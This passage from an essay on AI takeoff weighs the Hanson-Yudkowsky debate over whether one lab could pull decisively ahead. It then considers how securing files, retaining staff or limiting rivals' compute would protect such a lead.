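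The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single project could get so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that economic progress comes from a very large number of mostly small innovations, made by many interdependent organizations. He thought that even a firm that builds better tools for building tools gets most of its improvements from outside. Such a firm does better by trading with others than by doing everything itself, so its advantage stays modest and the whole economy speeds up with it.

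Yudkowsky replied that a mind able to improve its own design would differ in kind from a firm that improves its tools, because each gain would make the next one easier. He also expected that AI projects with different designs would struggle to exchange what they had learned. This fits his argument about evolution, since firms can't accumulate improvements through faithful copying but an AI project could.

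They disagreed mainly about whether progress consists of many small pieces or a few large ones, and how easily the pieces move between projects. The evidence about AI labs is mixed on the first point. Microsoft's 69% gain came from a long series of small improvements, as Hanson would expect, but the transformer alone accounts for much of the progress since 2012. On the second point, Hanson's view that the pieces move easily has held up better so far. Researchers change labs, papers and products reveal methods, and no lab has built a large lead since GPT-4. All the labs also buy chips from a few suppliers, and research inside one lab can't quickly replace a chip factory.

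Hanson's argument gets weaker if labs stop exchanging staff, models and knowledge. A lab whose AI does most of the research needs fewer hires from its rivals, can keep its best models private and has more reason to withhold what it knows. METR estimates that AI is behind most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which is some evidence that self-improvement within one lab is becoming important. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That would be a takeoff of months, which Bostrom thought could leave either one project ahead or several close together.

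### Files, staff and chips

A lab or government that wants to protect a lead can secure the files, keep the staff or limit rivals' access to compute. How well each measure works depends on where the know-how is.

| Measure | If secrets explain the lead | If people's know-how explains it | If AI has absorbed the know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting files | Helps a lot, but staff can still carry secrets out | Protects the current model and little else | Protects most of the lead |
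| Retaining staff | Works only if nearly everyone who knows the secrets stays | Protects the lead if enough of each team stays | Matters less, except for people with access to the files |
| Limiting rivals' compute | Makes stolen methods less useful | Gives rivals fewer large runs to learn from | Also reduces the number of researchers they can run |

Protecting files becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, because a single breach could give several groups a copy of the AI that holds the leader's know-how and does its research. But good security also raises the risk that one developer will dominate, because it removes one of the ways rivals have kept up.

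Pay and loyalty will probably matter less for keeping know-how inside a lab, because a researcher who leaves an automated lab will leave most of it behind. If this is right, the enormous pay offers of 2025 should become rarer as AI takes over more of the work, unless labs are paying for the few people whose judgment AI can't yet match. An employee who can copy the weights could still take much of the know-how, and the best protection against that is to give very few people access.

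Limiting a rival's compute works under every account, so it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which account is right. If a limit instead applied to everyone and left all the labs with the same number of chips, their rank would depend entirely on methods and organization, and they would be more tempted to steal each other's files. But the limit would also slow progress, and a lead of a few months is less likely to become permanent in a slower takeoff.
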